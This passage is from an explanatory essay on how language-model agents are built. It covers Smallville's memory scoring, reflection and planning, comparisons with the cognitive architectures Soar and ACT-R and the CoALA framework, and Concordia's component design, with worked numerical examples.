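*Relevance* is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the query, which is text describing the current question or situation. If someone asks Greta about the rain, a search by similarity alone could miss the note about Mr Doyle's burst pipe. The note might still reach the prompt because it is recent and a customer's emergency is fairly important.

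The three numbers are on different scales, so the program first rescales each to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The program sets the lowest recency among the memories under consideration to 0 and the highest to 1. It scales importance and relevance the same way.

Suppose a student is talking to a classmate about what to study for a chemistry test, and her stream holds just three memories. She had breakfast an hour ago, she discussed the test with her teacher yesterday, and she went through a break-up last week. These are invented values for each, assuming that the program hasn't retrieved any of them since:

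| Memory | Hours ago | Recency | Importance | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 1 | 0.995 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Talk about the test | 24 | 0.887 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Break-up | 168 | 0.431 | 9 | 0.1 |

After rescaling, they become:

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 1.14 |
| Talk about the test | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 2.38 |
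| Break-up | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

For instance, the importance of the talk is (6 − 2) / (9 − 2) = 0.57. The talk has the highest total score by a wide margin, although it is neither the newest memory nor the most important. The program adds the highest-scoring memories to the prompt until the prompt is full.

Because of rescaling, a memory's score depends on what else is in the stream. If the stream also contained a fourth memory, that the student moved into her dormitory six weeks ago, with importance 5 and similarity 0.1, the lowest recency before rescaling would be nearly 0. The break-up's rescaled recency would then rise from 0 to 0.43 and its total to 1.43, putting it above breakfast.

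The same rescaling exaggerates small differences. Smallville ran for two game days, over which recency falls only from 1 to 0.79. Rescaling stretches that gap to the full range, so in a simulation this short, a two-day-old memory scores 0 for recency. Similarly, the most relevant memory scores 1 for relevance even if nothing in the stream has much to do with the query.

### Whether the weights are really equal

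The general formula multiplies each of the three terms by a weight. Park and colleagues wrote that they set all three weights to 1, and *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* reports that their released code does the same. Anyone reproducing the results should check the retrieval file itself, because that report is secondhand and weights can enter a program in more than one place.

The weights can change which memories are selected. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapted the score for agents that write software, with weights of 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance. With those weights, the rescaled values in the student's example give scores of 0.93 for breakfast, 4.55 for the talk and 2.00 for the break-up. The talk still comes first, but if the prompt has room for two memories, the second is now the break-up instead of breakfast.

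Other descendants have made their own choices:

| System | What it changed |
|---|---|
| *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025), a design for digital doubles of real people | Keeps equal weights, but can add extra points for chosen keywords or kinds of memory |
| *AURA* (2026), a design for agents that look for needs a user hasn't stated | Weights importance at 0.4 and the other two at 0.3; divides importance by 10, so that it doesn't depend on other memories |
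| LangChain, a software library for building agents | Gives importance a default weight of 0.15 |
| Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, from a library for simulations | Adds recency and importance, and does not yet include relevance |

With so many versions in use, it is hard to believe that any one set of weights reflects a fact about memory. An engineer can reasonably choose whichever works best for the job, but someone has to test it on that job. *Measure Before You Manage* ran a small test of this kind. On the eight programming tasks that its agents completed under every method, they averaged 0.75 repeated actions per task with the three-part score and 1.125 with a method that favoured the newest material. With so few tasks, the difference could easily be chance, and the importance ratings required 285 extra model calls.

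Another weakness of the importance rating is that the model rates each memory once and never updates the score. If a character meets a stranger in the park and the stranger later becomes her employer, the first meeting keeps its original low score. *MEMOIR* (2026) tries to correct this by updating importance with a running statistic, without a model call for each stored memory.

### Reflection

A *reflection* is a general conclusion that the model draws from stored memories and that the program stores as a new memory. The program adds up the importance scores of recent events and starts a round of reflection when the total passes 150. That takes 76 events rated 2 or 19 events rated 8, so reflection happens more often on dramatic days. In practice, characters reflected two or three times a day.

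Each round has three steps. First, the program gives the model the latest 100 entries in the stream and asks for the "3 most salient high-level questions" that they could answer. For Klaus, one of the questions was about his relationship with Maria Lopez. Next, the program uses each question as a query and retrieves the memories that score highest for it, which can include much older ones. Finally, it numbers those memories and puts them in a prompt that ends:

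> What 5 high-level insights can you infer from the above statements?

The prompt also includes an instruction to cite the numbers of the statements that support each insight. In one answer, the model described Klaus as "dedicated to his research on gentrification" and cited four statements. The program stores this description in the stream with links to those four memories.

Later rounds can use that reflection as evidence for new ones, forming a tree with observations at the bottom and increasingly general conclusions above them. Once Klaus had reflections about his own love of research and Maria's, the model had him choose Maria over Wolfgang.

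The links help a researcher trace where a belief came from, but they don't guarantee that the conclusion follows from the evidence, because the same model drew the conclusion and chose the citations. Once the program has stored a reflection, it retrieves it like any other memory. The model's guess that Tom wanted to go home became a fact in Greta's next prompt in much the same way, but a reflection can stay in use for the rest of the simulation.

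### Planning from the day down to the minute

At the start of each day, the program gives the model a summary of the character and a summary of the day before. The prompt for Eddy Lin, a music student, ends in the middle of a list:

> Here is Eddy's plan today in broad strokes: 1)

The model fills in five to eight parts of the day's plan, such as classes from 10 am and work on a composition from 1 pm to 5 pm. Further calls to the model divide the composition work into hours, beginning with an hour of brainstorming, and then into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. In this finer plan, Eddy has a snack at 4 pm and takes a short walk at 4:05 pm. The program adds this detail only for the near future, since later parts of the plan may change.

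Every item in a plan has a place, a starting time and a duration, and the program stores the plans in the memory stream too. Klaus now has lunch once, at noon in Hobbs Cafe, then works in the library at 1 pm and takes a walk at 3 pm. The model no longer has to generate a plausible activity for a student at that time of day from scratch every half hour.

The program also has to turn the plan into movement on a map. It stores the town as a tree, in which a house contains a kitchen and the kitchen contains a stove, and converts the relevant branches into English. For Eddy's walk, it lists the areas he knows and prompts the model to choose one. The model picks the family's house and, within it, the garden. An ordinary path-finding program then moves the figure across the screen. If a character makes espresso, the program prompts the model for the effect on the coffee machine, and the model changes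 the machine's state from "off" to "brewing coffee".

### Reacting to other characters

At every step of the game, the program gives the model the character's latest observations and prompts it to decide whether the character should continue with the plan or react. It did this, for example, when John Lin saw his son Eddy out for a walk.

The program found the memories of Eddy for that prompt with two searches, one for John's relationship with Eddy and one using a description of what Eddy was doing. If the model recommends a reaction, the program discards the rest of the character's plan and has the model write a new one starting from that moment.

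If the reaction involves talking, the program generates a conversation one line at a time. John's first line comes from a prompt with his memories of Eddy, and Eddy's reply comes from a prompt with his memories of John and the conversation so far. They take turns until the model has one of them end the conversation. Neither prompt includes the other character's memories, so John can know only what he has seen or what Eddy has told him.

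In the released code, a step runs in the order perceive, retrieve, plan, reflect, execute. Reflection comes after planning, so a new conclusion can't affect the plan until a later step.

*The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2023) describes nearly every part of the design as a kind of summarising. Retrieval extracts a few memories from thousands, reflection condenses them into conclusions, and the emojis above the characters' heads summarise what they are doing. This fits the engineering view well, since most of the components are there to determine what goes into the prompt.

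### How news of a party spread

At the start, Park and colleagues gave Isabella one special memory of wanting to hold a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 pm on 14 February. They also gave Maria a crush on Klaus. They scripted nothing else about the party.

Isabella's intention could affect her behaviour only if the program retrieved it and included it in a prompt. Park (2024) uses her as the example in *Architecting Generative Agents*, a lecture for students at Stanford. When Isabella is asked what she is excited about, the program retrieves memories of ordering decorations and researching ideas for the party. The model can use these memories to produce a plan to decorate the cafe, an action such as going out to buy supplies, or a reflection that she enjoys organising events.

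Her plan then brought her into contact with other people. When a customer came into view, the program recorded an observation and used the model to determine whether Isabella should react. Often she reacted by inviting the customer to the party. The program stored the conversation in both characters' memory streams. Maria heard about the party this way and agreed to help decorate. That night she invited Klaus, presumably because one of her prompts included both the party and her crush on him.

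By the end of the two days, 12 characters besides Isabella knew about the party. Park and colleagues asked all 25, and for each one who said yes, they found the conversation in which the character had heard the news. Five came to the cafe at the right time. Of the seven who had heard but stayed away, three gave a reason, such as Rajiv, a painter who was busy with a show. The other four said they were interested, and retrieval could find the invitation in their memory streams when someone asked, but they had not included the party in their plans for the day.

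News of Sam Moore's candidacy for mayor, which only Sam knew about at the start, also spread, reaching eight characters. The number of pairs of characters who knew of each other rose from about 50 to 222 out of a possible 300 (from 16.7% to 74%).

This was an impressive result for 2023, when a game designer would have had to script each guest. It shows that the full set of components can produce this behavior, but not which components were necessary, because Park and colleagues ran the town only with all of them in place. They removed components only for the interviews, which used memories that the complete version had already built up. This was sensible, since separate simulations would have diverged and been hard to compare, and a single run already cost thousands of dollars. Still, we don't know from this experiment how many guests would have come if, say, the characters had never reflected.

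### Where the characters failed

Some failures came from retrieval. Rajiv told an interviewer that he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom Moreno said he was "actually not sure if there is a Valentine's Day party", but he remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at the party. The program had retrieved the memory of that plan but not the memory of the invitation. A person would be unlikely to be sure of what to discuss at a party while doubting that there was one.

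The characters rarely invented whole events. Only six of 453 answers about whether they knew of other characters were false claims. More often they added details to something true. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for mayor, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had mentioned. Yuriko Yamamoto said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*. The neighbour's name was in her memories, but the book could only have come from the model's weights, and no component separates the facts Yuriko has learned from those in the weights. Park and colleagues also warn that someone could talk a character into remembering an event that never happened.

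More memory sometimes made behaviour worse. At first many characters had lunch at the cafe, but as they learned about more places, some began going to the bar at midday, though Park and colleagues had intended it for the evening. Others walked into an occupied bathroom in the dormitory, since dormitory bathrooms usually fit several people, or entered shops that had closed at five. Park and colleagues suggest renaming the bathroom a "one-person bathroom". That would probably work, but someone has to notice each missing fact and write it down, which is a milder form of the hand-scripting that the language model was supposed to replace.

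The characters were also too polite. Mei Lin often greeted her husband formally and ended conversations with "It was good talking to you as always." Park and colleagues suspected the cause was *instruction tuning*, the extra training that makes a language model follow requests helpfully. This training may also have helped the characters organize the party, because agreeable characters pass on invitations and offer to decorate.

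Isabella drifted from her persona because she was polite and remembered her conversations. Other characters suggested that her party should include a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event. These ideas had little to do with her interests, but she rarely said no. The conversations became memories, and over time other people's interests shaped her own. When asked whether she liked English literature, she replied, "Yes, I'm very interested in literature!" Klaus, a sociology student, may have drifted in the same way. By the end, he described an interest in "medication development, and mathematical patterns in nature", which sounds more like his neighbours' work than his. Storage and retrieval worked, but the characters still became less like their original personas.

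## Second view: an agent with components is a cognitive architecture

A *cognitive architecture* is a program with named memories and a fixed control cycle, to which users add the knowledge for each task. Researchers have been building them since at least the 1980s, long before language models. On the second view, an agent with components is a cognitive architecture in which a language model replaces many of the hand-written rules.

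*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) sets out this view as a framework called CoALA. *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2025) approaches the comparison from research on cognitive architectures. John Laird is one of the creators of Soar, which is among the best known of them. Judging the comparison requires knowing how older programs such as Soar work.

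### Rules that act on a working memory

Sumers and colleagues illustrate production systems, the sets of if-then rules that Newell favoured, with a small example from *Human Problem Solving*, his 1972 book with Herbert Simon. The example is a thermostat with four rules (the temperatures are in Fahrenheit):

```
above 70 and below 72      ->  stop
below 32                   ->  call for repairs; turn on electric heater
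below 70 and furnace off   ->  turn on furnace
above 72 and furnace on    ->  turn off furnace
```

The working memory holds the temperature and the state of the furnace. At 65 degrees with the furnace off, only the third rule matches, so the program turns the furnace on. At 30 degrees with the furnace off, the second and third rules both match, and the program needs some way to choose between them.

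One way is to put the rules in order of priority. Sumers and colleagues show how much the order can do with three rules that divide a number by five. The number is a row of strokes, and the program always applies the first rule that fits:

```
1.  *|||||     ->  |*
2.  *          ->  *   (and halt)
3.  (nothing)  ->  *
```

Given eleven strokes, the program can't use the first two rules because there is no star yet, so rule 3 puts one at the front. Rule 1 then twice exchanges five strokes after the star for one stroke before it:

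```
|||||||||||  ->  *|||||||||||  ->  |*||||||  ->  ||*|
```

Rule 2 halts the program, and the answer is 2 remainder 1. If rule 2 had been at the top of the list, the program would have halted as soon as the star appeared. The order of the rules is a simple example of the control structure that Newell found missing from psychologists' diagrams.

### How Soar decides, gets stuck and learns

Soar stores its rules in a procedural memory and the current situation in a working memory. It also has a semantic memory for facts and an episodic memory, which automatically saves what has been in working memory. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes how these memories work together.

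Soar's rules propose, compare and carry out *operators*, which are possible actions. All matching rules fire at once, so they can propose several operators. A fixed procedure then picks one operator, and further rules carry it out. In models of human behaviour, selecting and carrying out one operator takes about 50 milliseconds.

Suppose Greta Holm, the shopkeeper, ran on Soar. One rule proposes closing the shop when no customer has come for an hour, and another proposes staying open when a customer is due. If both rules apply and no other rule ranks one proposal above the other, Soar reaches an *impasse*. The Soar manual lists three kinds: no rule proposes an operator, the rules propose several but don't provide enough information to choose one, or Soar has chosen an operator but lacks the knowledge to carry it out.

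Soar responds to an impasse by creating a *substate*, a smaller problem inside the original one, with a record of what went wrong. In Greta's substate, other rules might show that if she closes, Mr Doyle will find the shop shut and his pipe will keep leaking, which produces a preference for staying open. Soar applies this preference to the original problem and deletes the substate.

Soar also learns from the result, through a process called *chunking*. It traces which facts led to the result and combines them into a new rule, perhaps "if a customer with an emergency is due before closing time, prefer staying open". The rule leaves out the rain, which played no part in the reasoning. The next time this situation arises, the new rule lets Soar decide without an impasse, whereas Greta's prompt chain would make the same three calls each time.

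### ACT-R's buffers and activation

Soar's developers mainly want to build capable agents, while those behind ACT-R, the other leading architecture, mainly want to model human behaviour and built in tighter limits. Soar's working memory can grow without limit, while ACT-R's is a fixed set of *buffers*, such as one for the current goal and one for a fact just retrieved from long-term memory. In ACT-R, only one rule fires at a time, and it can test only what is in the buffers. An ACT-R model therefore has to keep storing intermediate results in long-term memory and fetching them back. Laird thinks Soar's design makes complex agents easier to build but is less likely to reproduce how people manage short-term memory.

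ACT-R also learns rules more slowly than Soar. It merges two rules that have fired in succession, but gives the new rule a low *utility*, an estimate of how useful the rule is. ACT-R has to learn the same rule several times before it replaces the original pair. Soar uses a new rule immediately, but researchers who wanted to model human skill learning closely had to modify it to need repetition too.

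Every item in ACT-R's long-term memory has an *activation*, a number that depends on how recently and how often the model has used the item. It represents how likely the item is to be useful again. Items with high activation are easier and faster to retrieve. The rules can't read or set these numbers, so a model can raise an item's activation only indirectly, for instance by rehearsing it.

### From rewriting strings to prompting

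Sumers and colleagues start their argument from the fact that production systems and language models both began as ways of processing strings of text. The logician Emil Post introduced production systems in 1943, and later work showed that they were equivalent to a simpler system with rules of the form XYZ → XWZ, which replace one part of a string and leave the rest unchanged.

A language model takes a prompt X and adds a continuation Y, which can be written as the rule X → XY. Many continuations are possible, so the model amounts to a huge collection of such rules, each with a probability P(Y | X). Each call picks one rule. Sumers and colleagues therefore describe a language model as a probabilistic production system.

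A program that adds text to the prompt before the model answers is also applying a rule to a string. In this table, Q is a question, A an answer, O some retrieved text and C a criticism:

| Method | What happens to the string |
|---|---|
| Ask directly | Q → Q A |
| Put worked examples first | Q → Q₁ A₁ Q₂ A₂ Q → Q₁ A₁ Q₂ A₂ Q A |
| Retrieve a document first | Q → Q O → Q O A |
| Have the model criticise its answer | Q → Q A → Q A C → Q A C A |

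Each addition changes which continuations are probable, so prompting plays the same role as the order of the rules in the division example. A prompt chain is a longer program of the same kind.

Rules alone don't make an agent, so the builders of Soar and similar programs added memories, senses and a procedure for choosing actions. Sumers and colleagues propose that the same additions can turn a language model into an agent. They say language models suit this role because the models lack two weaknesses that made the old architectures unpopular. Those programs could handle only situations that could be described in logic, and people had to write many rules for them.

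The early steps of this argument mostly change the notation. Any program that adds text to text fits the form X → XY, including the autocomplete on a phone, so the notation can't show that Soar's control cycle suits a language model. The test is whether the borrowed structure helps people build agents or notice what their agents lack.

### Four memories, two kinds of action and a loop

CoALA borrows Soar's division of memory:

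| Memory | In Soar | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The current situation, goals and intermediate results | Variables that the program keeps between calls and copies into prompts |
| Episodic | Saved contents of working memory | Records of earlier events |
| Semantic | Facts | Facts about the world and the agent, including the model's own conclusions |
| Procedural | Rules | The model's weights and the program's code |

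Actions are either external, such as moving a robot arm or replying to a customer, or internal. The three internal actions are *retrieval*, which copies something from long-term memory into working memory; *reasoning*, which uses the language model to produce new contents for working memory; and *learning*, which writes to long-term memory. In each turn of the decision loop, the agent proposes one or more actions, evaluates them if there are several, selects one and carries it out.

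Sumers and colleagues used these terms to compare agents whose builders had described them differently. SayCan, which controls a kitchen robot, picks from 551 fixed skills and has no internal actions. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions such as searching Wikipedia, but has no long-term memory of events or facts. Voyager plays the game Minecraft, writes short programs for jobs such as fighting a zombie, and saves the ones that work. The characters in Smallville can perform every kind of action, but the program proposes one action at a time without comparing it with others. Tree of Thoughts compares alternatives when it solves puzzles, but stores nothing afterwards.

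The scheme also raises practical questions for a designer, such as what an agent should be allowed to change. Sumers and colleagues suggest that an imaginary shopping assistant should be able to read and write its records of past conversations, but only read the list of goods and its own code. An agent that can rewrite its code might introduce bugs or act against its designers' intentions.

The categories are less distinct in a real program than in the table. Sumers and colleagues classify Smallville's observations as episodic memory and its reflections as semantic memory, but Park and colleagues' program keeps both in one list and scores them with the same formula. *Always-On Agents* describes this as a general difference from the older architectures. Soar and ACT-R enforced the boundaries between types of memory, while language-model agents often store skills, facts and past events as the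 same kind of text entry with different tags.

In Soar, how an item is retrieved depends on which memory holds it. A search of semantic memory favours items with high activation. A search of episodic memory returns the most recent episode that fully matches the cue, and the agent can then step forward to find out what happened next. Smallville's retrieval formula has no equivalent of stepping forward.

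It can even be unclear what belongs to the agent. Wikipedia could count as an agent's semantic memory or as part of its surroundings. Sumers and colleagues would count the public site as surroundings, but a private copy as memory if only the agent can edit it. They let builders choose another framing as long as they use it consistently. That is fine for a shared vocabulary, but a psychologist who draws a box for a memory store is making a claim that could be false.

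### Readable rules and unreadable weights

Anyone can see from the thermostat's third rule why the furnace came on, and can predict what deleting that rule would do. Nobody can read a language model's billions of weights this way, and the model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. Sumers and colleagues call this opaqueness the primary disadvantage of language models compared with production systems. They advise using hand-written code sparingly, for general procedures that make up for the model's weaknesses, because code is readable but works poorly in situations its author didn't anticipate.

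Another difference is that Soar can detect when its rules don't determine what to do next, which is its most distinctive feature. It can do this because a rule either matches or doesn't. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token for any prompt, so it always produces something. It may produce "I don't know", but that won't change what the agent does next unless the program checks for it.

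Some builders have the model check its own previous answer. Wray and colleagues call this *step-wise reflection* and regard it as a new pattern with no exact counterpart in the older architectures. They also point out that the check can be as unreliable as the answer and might itself need checking.

*NL2GenSym* (2025) instead keeps Soar and uses the language model to write its rules. The rules stay readable and Soar's impasses remain. But such a system is a cognitive architecture because it contains Soar, so it doesn't support the idea that prompts and stored text amount to one.

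### Smallville's memory and human episodic memory

If an agent's memory component corresponds to a type of memory in a cognitive architecture, the two should share more than a name. Wray and colleagues compare agents with architectures using *cognitive design patterns*, which are functions or memories that recur across many architectures even where the details differ. One is episodic memory, the memory of what has happened to oneself. Park and colleagues didn't use the term for their characters' memories, but other researchers often cite Smallville as an example of it.

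The checklist comes from earlier work by Andrew Nuxoll and Laird, who gave Soar an episodic memory modelled on what psychologists know about the human kind. Wray and colleagues reach these verdicts on Smallville:

| Feature of episodic memory | Does Smallville have it? |
|---|---|
| Stores experiences automatically | Partly |
| Records the agent's own life | Yes |
| Distinguishes remembering the past from knowing about the present | Unclear |
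| Divides experience into episodes where events begin and end | No |
| Stores memories that cover different lengths of time | Yes |
| Uses cues from the present situation to retrieve memories | Partly |
| Retrieves memories without a deliberate attempt | Yes |
| Lets the agent deliberately search for a memory | No |
| Retrieves a memory more easily when its original surroundings recur | Partly |

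Psychologists call the last feature *encoding specificity*. Someone who walks into their childhood home may suddenly remember things that happened there, because the memories include the rooms. A Smallville memory is a sentence about an event and includes few of the surroundings. If Isabella heard a piece of gossip while it was raining, and the stored sentence doesn't mention the rain, another rainy day won't remind her of the gossip. The program compares the meanings of the sentence and the query, not the situations they come from.

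Two of the verdicts are debatable. Wray and colleagues deny that the characters divide experience into episodes, citing a reflection after every 100 observations. The total importance of recent events actually triggers reflection, and 100 is the number of entries the program then reads. So the timing depends on events, but not on where they begin and end. The "no" for deliberate search is also a little harsh. During reflection, the model writes questions that the program uses to search the memory stream, although this happens on a fixed trigger, not because a character is trying to remember something.

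Even with those two changed to "partly", Smallville would have only three of the nine features in full. A designer might not want all of them. The comparison is most useful for suggesting experiments, such as testing whether characters would reflect more sensibly if the program waited until an event was over.

### Recency compared with activation

Smallville's recency score and ACT-R's activation both make old memories harder to retrieve, and both rise again when the program uses a memory. Their formulas show how different they are. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1999), in *Practice and Retention*, calculate the strength of a memory by adding up a contribution from every past use. Each contribution is t^−d, where t is the time since that use and d sets how quickly it fades. ACT-R's activation is the natural logarithm of the total, as *KT Learning Lab 5*, a set of teaching notes, gives it:

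B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

*ACT-R*, an online guide to the equations, gives 0.5 as the standard value of d. Suppose a program used one memory 1, 10 and 100 hours ago, and another only once, an hour ago. For the first memory, the three uses contribute 1, 0.316 and 0.1, which add up to 1.416, so B = ln 1.416 ≈ 0.35. For the second, B = ln 1 = 0. Smallville's rule is 0.995^h, where h is the number of hours since the last use. It gives both memories 0.995 because it ignores earlier uses.

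The two formulas can also rank memories in opposite orders. The third row of this table is a memory that the program used ten times yesterday, 25 hours ago:

| When the program used the memory | ACT-R activation | Smallville recency |
|---|---|---|
| Once, 1 hour ago | 0 | 0.995 |
| 1, 10 and 100 hours ago | 0.35 | 0.995 |
| Ten times, 25 hours ago | 0.69 | 0.882 |

In ACT-R, a memory's activation, B, determines how likely the model is to recall it. The teaching notes give the probability as 1 / (1 + e^((τ − B)/s)), where τ is a threshold and s is the amount of noise. With invented values of 0 for τ and 0.25 for s, the memory with one use has a 50% chance of being recalled, and the one with three uses has about an 80% chance.

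Forgetting also follows a different curve. The recency score loses half a percent every hour, however old the memory is. In ACT-R, the contribution of a single use falls by half between the first hour and the fourth, and by half again by the sixteenth. Anderson and colleagues fitted their equation to five experiments in which people had up to 240 practice trials, and it accounts for both how memory improves with practice and how it fades afterwards. Park and colleagues didn't need a human forgetting curve and didn't test theirs against one.

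Frequency does affect the memories of Smallville's characters in another way. When an ACT-R model stores something it already knows, the existing memory gets stronger. In Smallville, the program added another entry to the stream each time Klaus passed Wolfgang in the dormitory. A character can therefore have many memories of Wolfgang without any one of them being strong.

*Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) uses a formula closer to ACT-R's. Its basic score is log(n + 1) − d log(Δt + 1), plus a term for importance, where n is the number of successful uses and Δt is the time since the most recent use. The score rises with the number of uses but ignores when the earlier ones happened, so it is the same for uses 1, 10 and 100 hours ago as for uses 1, 2 and 3 hours ago. ACT-R scores these at 0.35 and 0.83. The paper describes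 the formula as an engineering approximation and does not claim equivalence to human cognition.

### What agents have taken from the older architectures

Smallville is only one agent, and an early one. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, took ten older architectures and looked for their mechanisms in recent software, including 42 systems that each specialise in a particular mechanism. They rated how deeply the recent systems had implemented each one:

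| Level | What the recent system has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | A similar idea or label | A prompt labelled "reflection" |
| D1 | A function with a similar role that a program can call | A function that saves and fetches memories |
| D2 | Explicit records and parts that match the older design | A stored record of an intention |
| D3 | A trigger that makes the mechanism act | A robot planner that asks for help when it is uncertain |
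| D4 | Experience that changes how the mechanism acts in future | A system that learns which memories to keep |

Fan and Lan found at least one system at D3 or D4 for nine of the ten architectures. The exception was Hearsay-II, in which specialised programs add partial solutions to a shared "blackboard" and a scheduler decides which program runs next. Current agent software shares messages but has no such scheduler.

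Fan and Lan coded ancestry separately from these ratings and found few cases where a recent system's mechanism was explicitly credited to an older architecture. Most of the other similar solutions seem to have been developed independently. That may support the second view more strongly than copying would, since it suggests that the old architectures dealt with problems any agent eventually meets.

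Recent systems mostly lack connections between mechanisms. When Soar reaches an impasse, for example, it identifies why it is stuck, works on the problem in a protected substate, returns the result and turns the reasoning into a rule that applies only under the right conditions. Fan and Lan found a system that chooses a remedy according to the type of error, another that can try a repair on a separate branch of its history, and others that learn from failures, but none of them combined all of Soar's steps in one process.

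In 2025, Wray and colleagues had already identified the last of those steps, which they call *knowledge compilation*, as a gap. Voyager saved its working programs, but few agents saved conclusions in plain English for later use. Reflexion used its notes on failures mainly to retry the same task, and ExpeL needed a separate training stage to produce its general lessons. By July 2026, Fan and Lan could list several systems that turn repeated work into reusable procedures and revise those procedures when they fail.

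Both papers also find that agents are poor at commitment. In many older architectures, an agent considers several goals or plans, commits to one, and reconsiders if circumstances change. ReAct has no explicit step for commitment. Four Smallville characters were interested in the Valentine's Day party but never put it in their plans, so their wish to go never became an intention. Only an experiment could show whether an explicit commitment step would have got them to the cafe, and Wray and colleagues likewise treat their proposals as ideas to be tested.

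Fan and Lan's other missing connections would do the following:

- combine a memory's activation with the time needed to retrieve it and its value for the next action
- have pieces of information compete for a small shared workspace, and learn from the results which to admit
- carry one estimate of uncertainty through every stage, so that it affects how much the agent spends on checking and when it stops.

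The reviewers began with six gaps but dropped one after finding that a system called GraSP already filled it, so the list isn't just a collection of older ideas they admired.

The ratings are provisional because they come from a single coder. Fan and Lan prepared material for a second person to recode every D3 and D4 rating, but had not yet reported the result. Each rating describes the most advanced system they found, so an ordinary agent may have nothing more than a label. They did not test whether filling the gaps would improve an agent. Some of Soar's and ACT-R's connections exist to explain human behaviour, and these might only slow an agent down.

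### Cognitive models as design templates

A builder can borrow from a model of one particular ability instead of a whole architecture. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, argue that such models are a good source of designs. They share CoALA's aim of connecting agents with cognitive science, but think CoALA leaves open how to build a particular agent. To fill this gap, they propose a *template*, a diagram in which each node is a language model or a tool and each arrow passes one node's output to another.

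One of their examples is an agent that helps a user decide what to say, based on a theory that speakers choose their words by imagining how listeners will take them. The agent lists advice, drafts some messages, describes the people who might hear them, simulates their reactions and picks the best draft. Human judges preferred its suggestions to those of simpler methods and of versions with parts removed. Another example, the Modular Agentic Planner, divides planning among components modelled on functions of the brain's prefrontal cortex, such as predicting what an action will do and watching for errors. It did well on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs.

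An arrow in a template shows both what information passes and which step comes next, so templates lose Stinson's distinction between data flow and control flow. This is convenient in a prompt chain but can be a poor fit for a theory of the mind. Templates also can't contain loops. If someone repeats a telephone number until they have dialled it, a template could describe only one repetition, and a program outside the template would have to run it again. Liu and colleagues treat Tree of Thoughts this way, with the template as a single round of its search.

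Liu and colleagues consider the objection that computers could search for good designs automatically. They reply that cognitive models would still give the search a sensible starting point, and that people can follow the steps of a cognitive model more easily than those of an arbitrary design. This is plausible, but their evidence is a collection of successes. It includes no comparison with equally careful designs that draw nothing from psychology, so we can't tell whether the psychology helped.

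A design can also work well even if the theory behind it is wrong about people. Wray and colleagues value their own patterns for what they do in an agent, whether or not human minds work the same way.

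## Third view: components are psychological theories that can be run

On the third view, the main question is whether human minds work the way the agent does, which an engineer can ignore. A researcher turns each box of a psychological theory into a component, puts the agent through an experiment, and compares its behaviour with people's. If the behaviour differs, the theory may need changing.

Vezhnevets and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team that built Concordia, made the clearest case for this view in 2023. Psychologists often distinguish associative processes, which learn regularities slowly and produce quick intuitions, from deliberate ones, which rely more on language and adapt faster to something new. Simulations of people have mostly modeled associative processes, for which neural networks are a natural fit. Theories of deliberation tend to be "arrow and box" diagrams, with boxes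 such as "what other people would think of this" that are hard to express as numbers. The team argued that language models remove this difficulty, because a programmer can describe a component's input, its output and what happens in between in English.

One of the examples released with Concordia recreates Cyberball, a standard experiment on social exclusion in which the other players stop throwing the ball to one participant. It also shows how to give the characters questionnaires like those psychologists give to human participants.

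### Updating a component and choosing an action

A Concordia character has several components and a long-term memory, which is a set of sentences. Each component holds one or more sentences of current text, such as "Alice is at work". New observations go directly into the memory.

In the update step, a component gets new text:

zⁱₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | fⁱ(zₜ, mₜ))

Here zⁱₜ is the text of component i at step t of the simulation, and zⁱₜ₊₁ is its text at the next step. Without the i, zₜ stands for the current texts of all the components, and mₜ is the memory. The function fⁱ is program code that turns zₜ and mₜ into a prompt, for instance by finding notes about Greta and adding "What kind of person is Greta?" The language model is p, the dot stands for any text it might produce, and the vertical bar means "given". The symbol ~ means that the program samples the new text from the model's probabilities.

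In the action step, the character does something:

aₜ ~ p(· | fᵃ(zₜ))

The action is aₜ, and fᵃ is the code that builds the last prompt. In the simplest case, this code joins the components' texts and adds a question about what the character does next. The memory mₜ doesn't appear in this formula, so a stored note can affect the action only if a component has put it into its text. This is why Greta would have forgotten Mr Doyle if her second call had left him out.

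Vezhnevets and colleagues remark that the two steps are "not fundamentally different". Both build a prompt and sample an answer, and they differ in where the answer goes. An answer sent to the character's other components is part of the character's thinking, while one sent to the *Game Master* is an action. The Game Master is an agent that runs the surroundings, like the storyteller in Dungeons & Dragons. It determines what happens when a character tries something, and tracks quantities such as money so that characters can't spend more than they have.

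Giving thoughts and actions the same form may be convenient for programmers, but it leaves little to distinguish them. If a component outputs "Greta is putting her coat on", where the program sends the sentence determines whether she is imagining it or doing it.

### One component acts and the rest supply context

In 2025, Vezhnevets and colleagues redesigned Concordia so that the software enforces this boundary. A character is now a named container, and everything else about it comes from the components a designer puts inside. Those that contribute text are now called *context components*, and the only one that chooses the character's actions is the *acting component*. The Game Master is also a container of components.

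When a character observes something, the program calls two functions on the components, *preobserve* and then *postobserve*. When the character has to act, the calls run in this order:

1. The program calls *preact* on all the context components, and each can return some text.
2. The acting component combines the texts and returns a single action.
3. The program calls *postact* on all the components, so that they can respond to the decision.

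If Greta decides to stay open, for example, a planning component could use the postact call to move her supper back an hour. Most components use only the observation calls or only the action calls.

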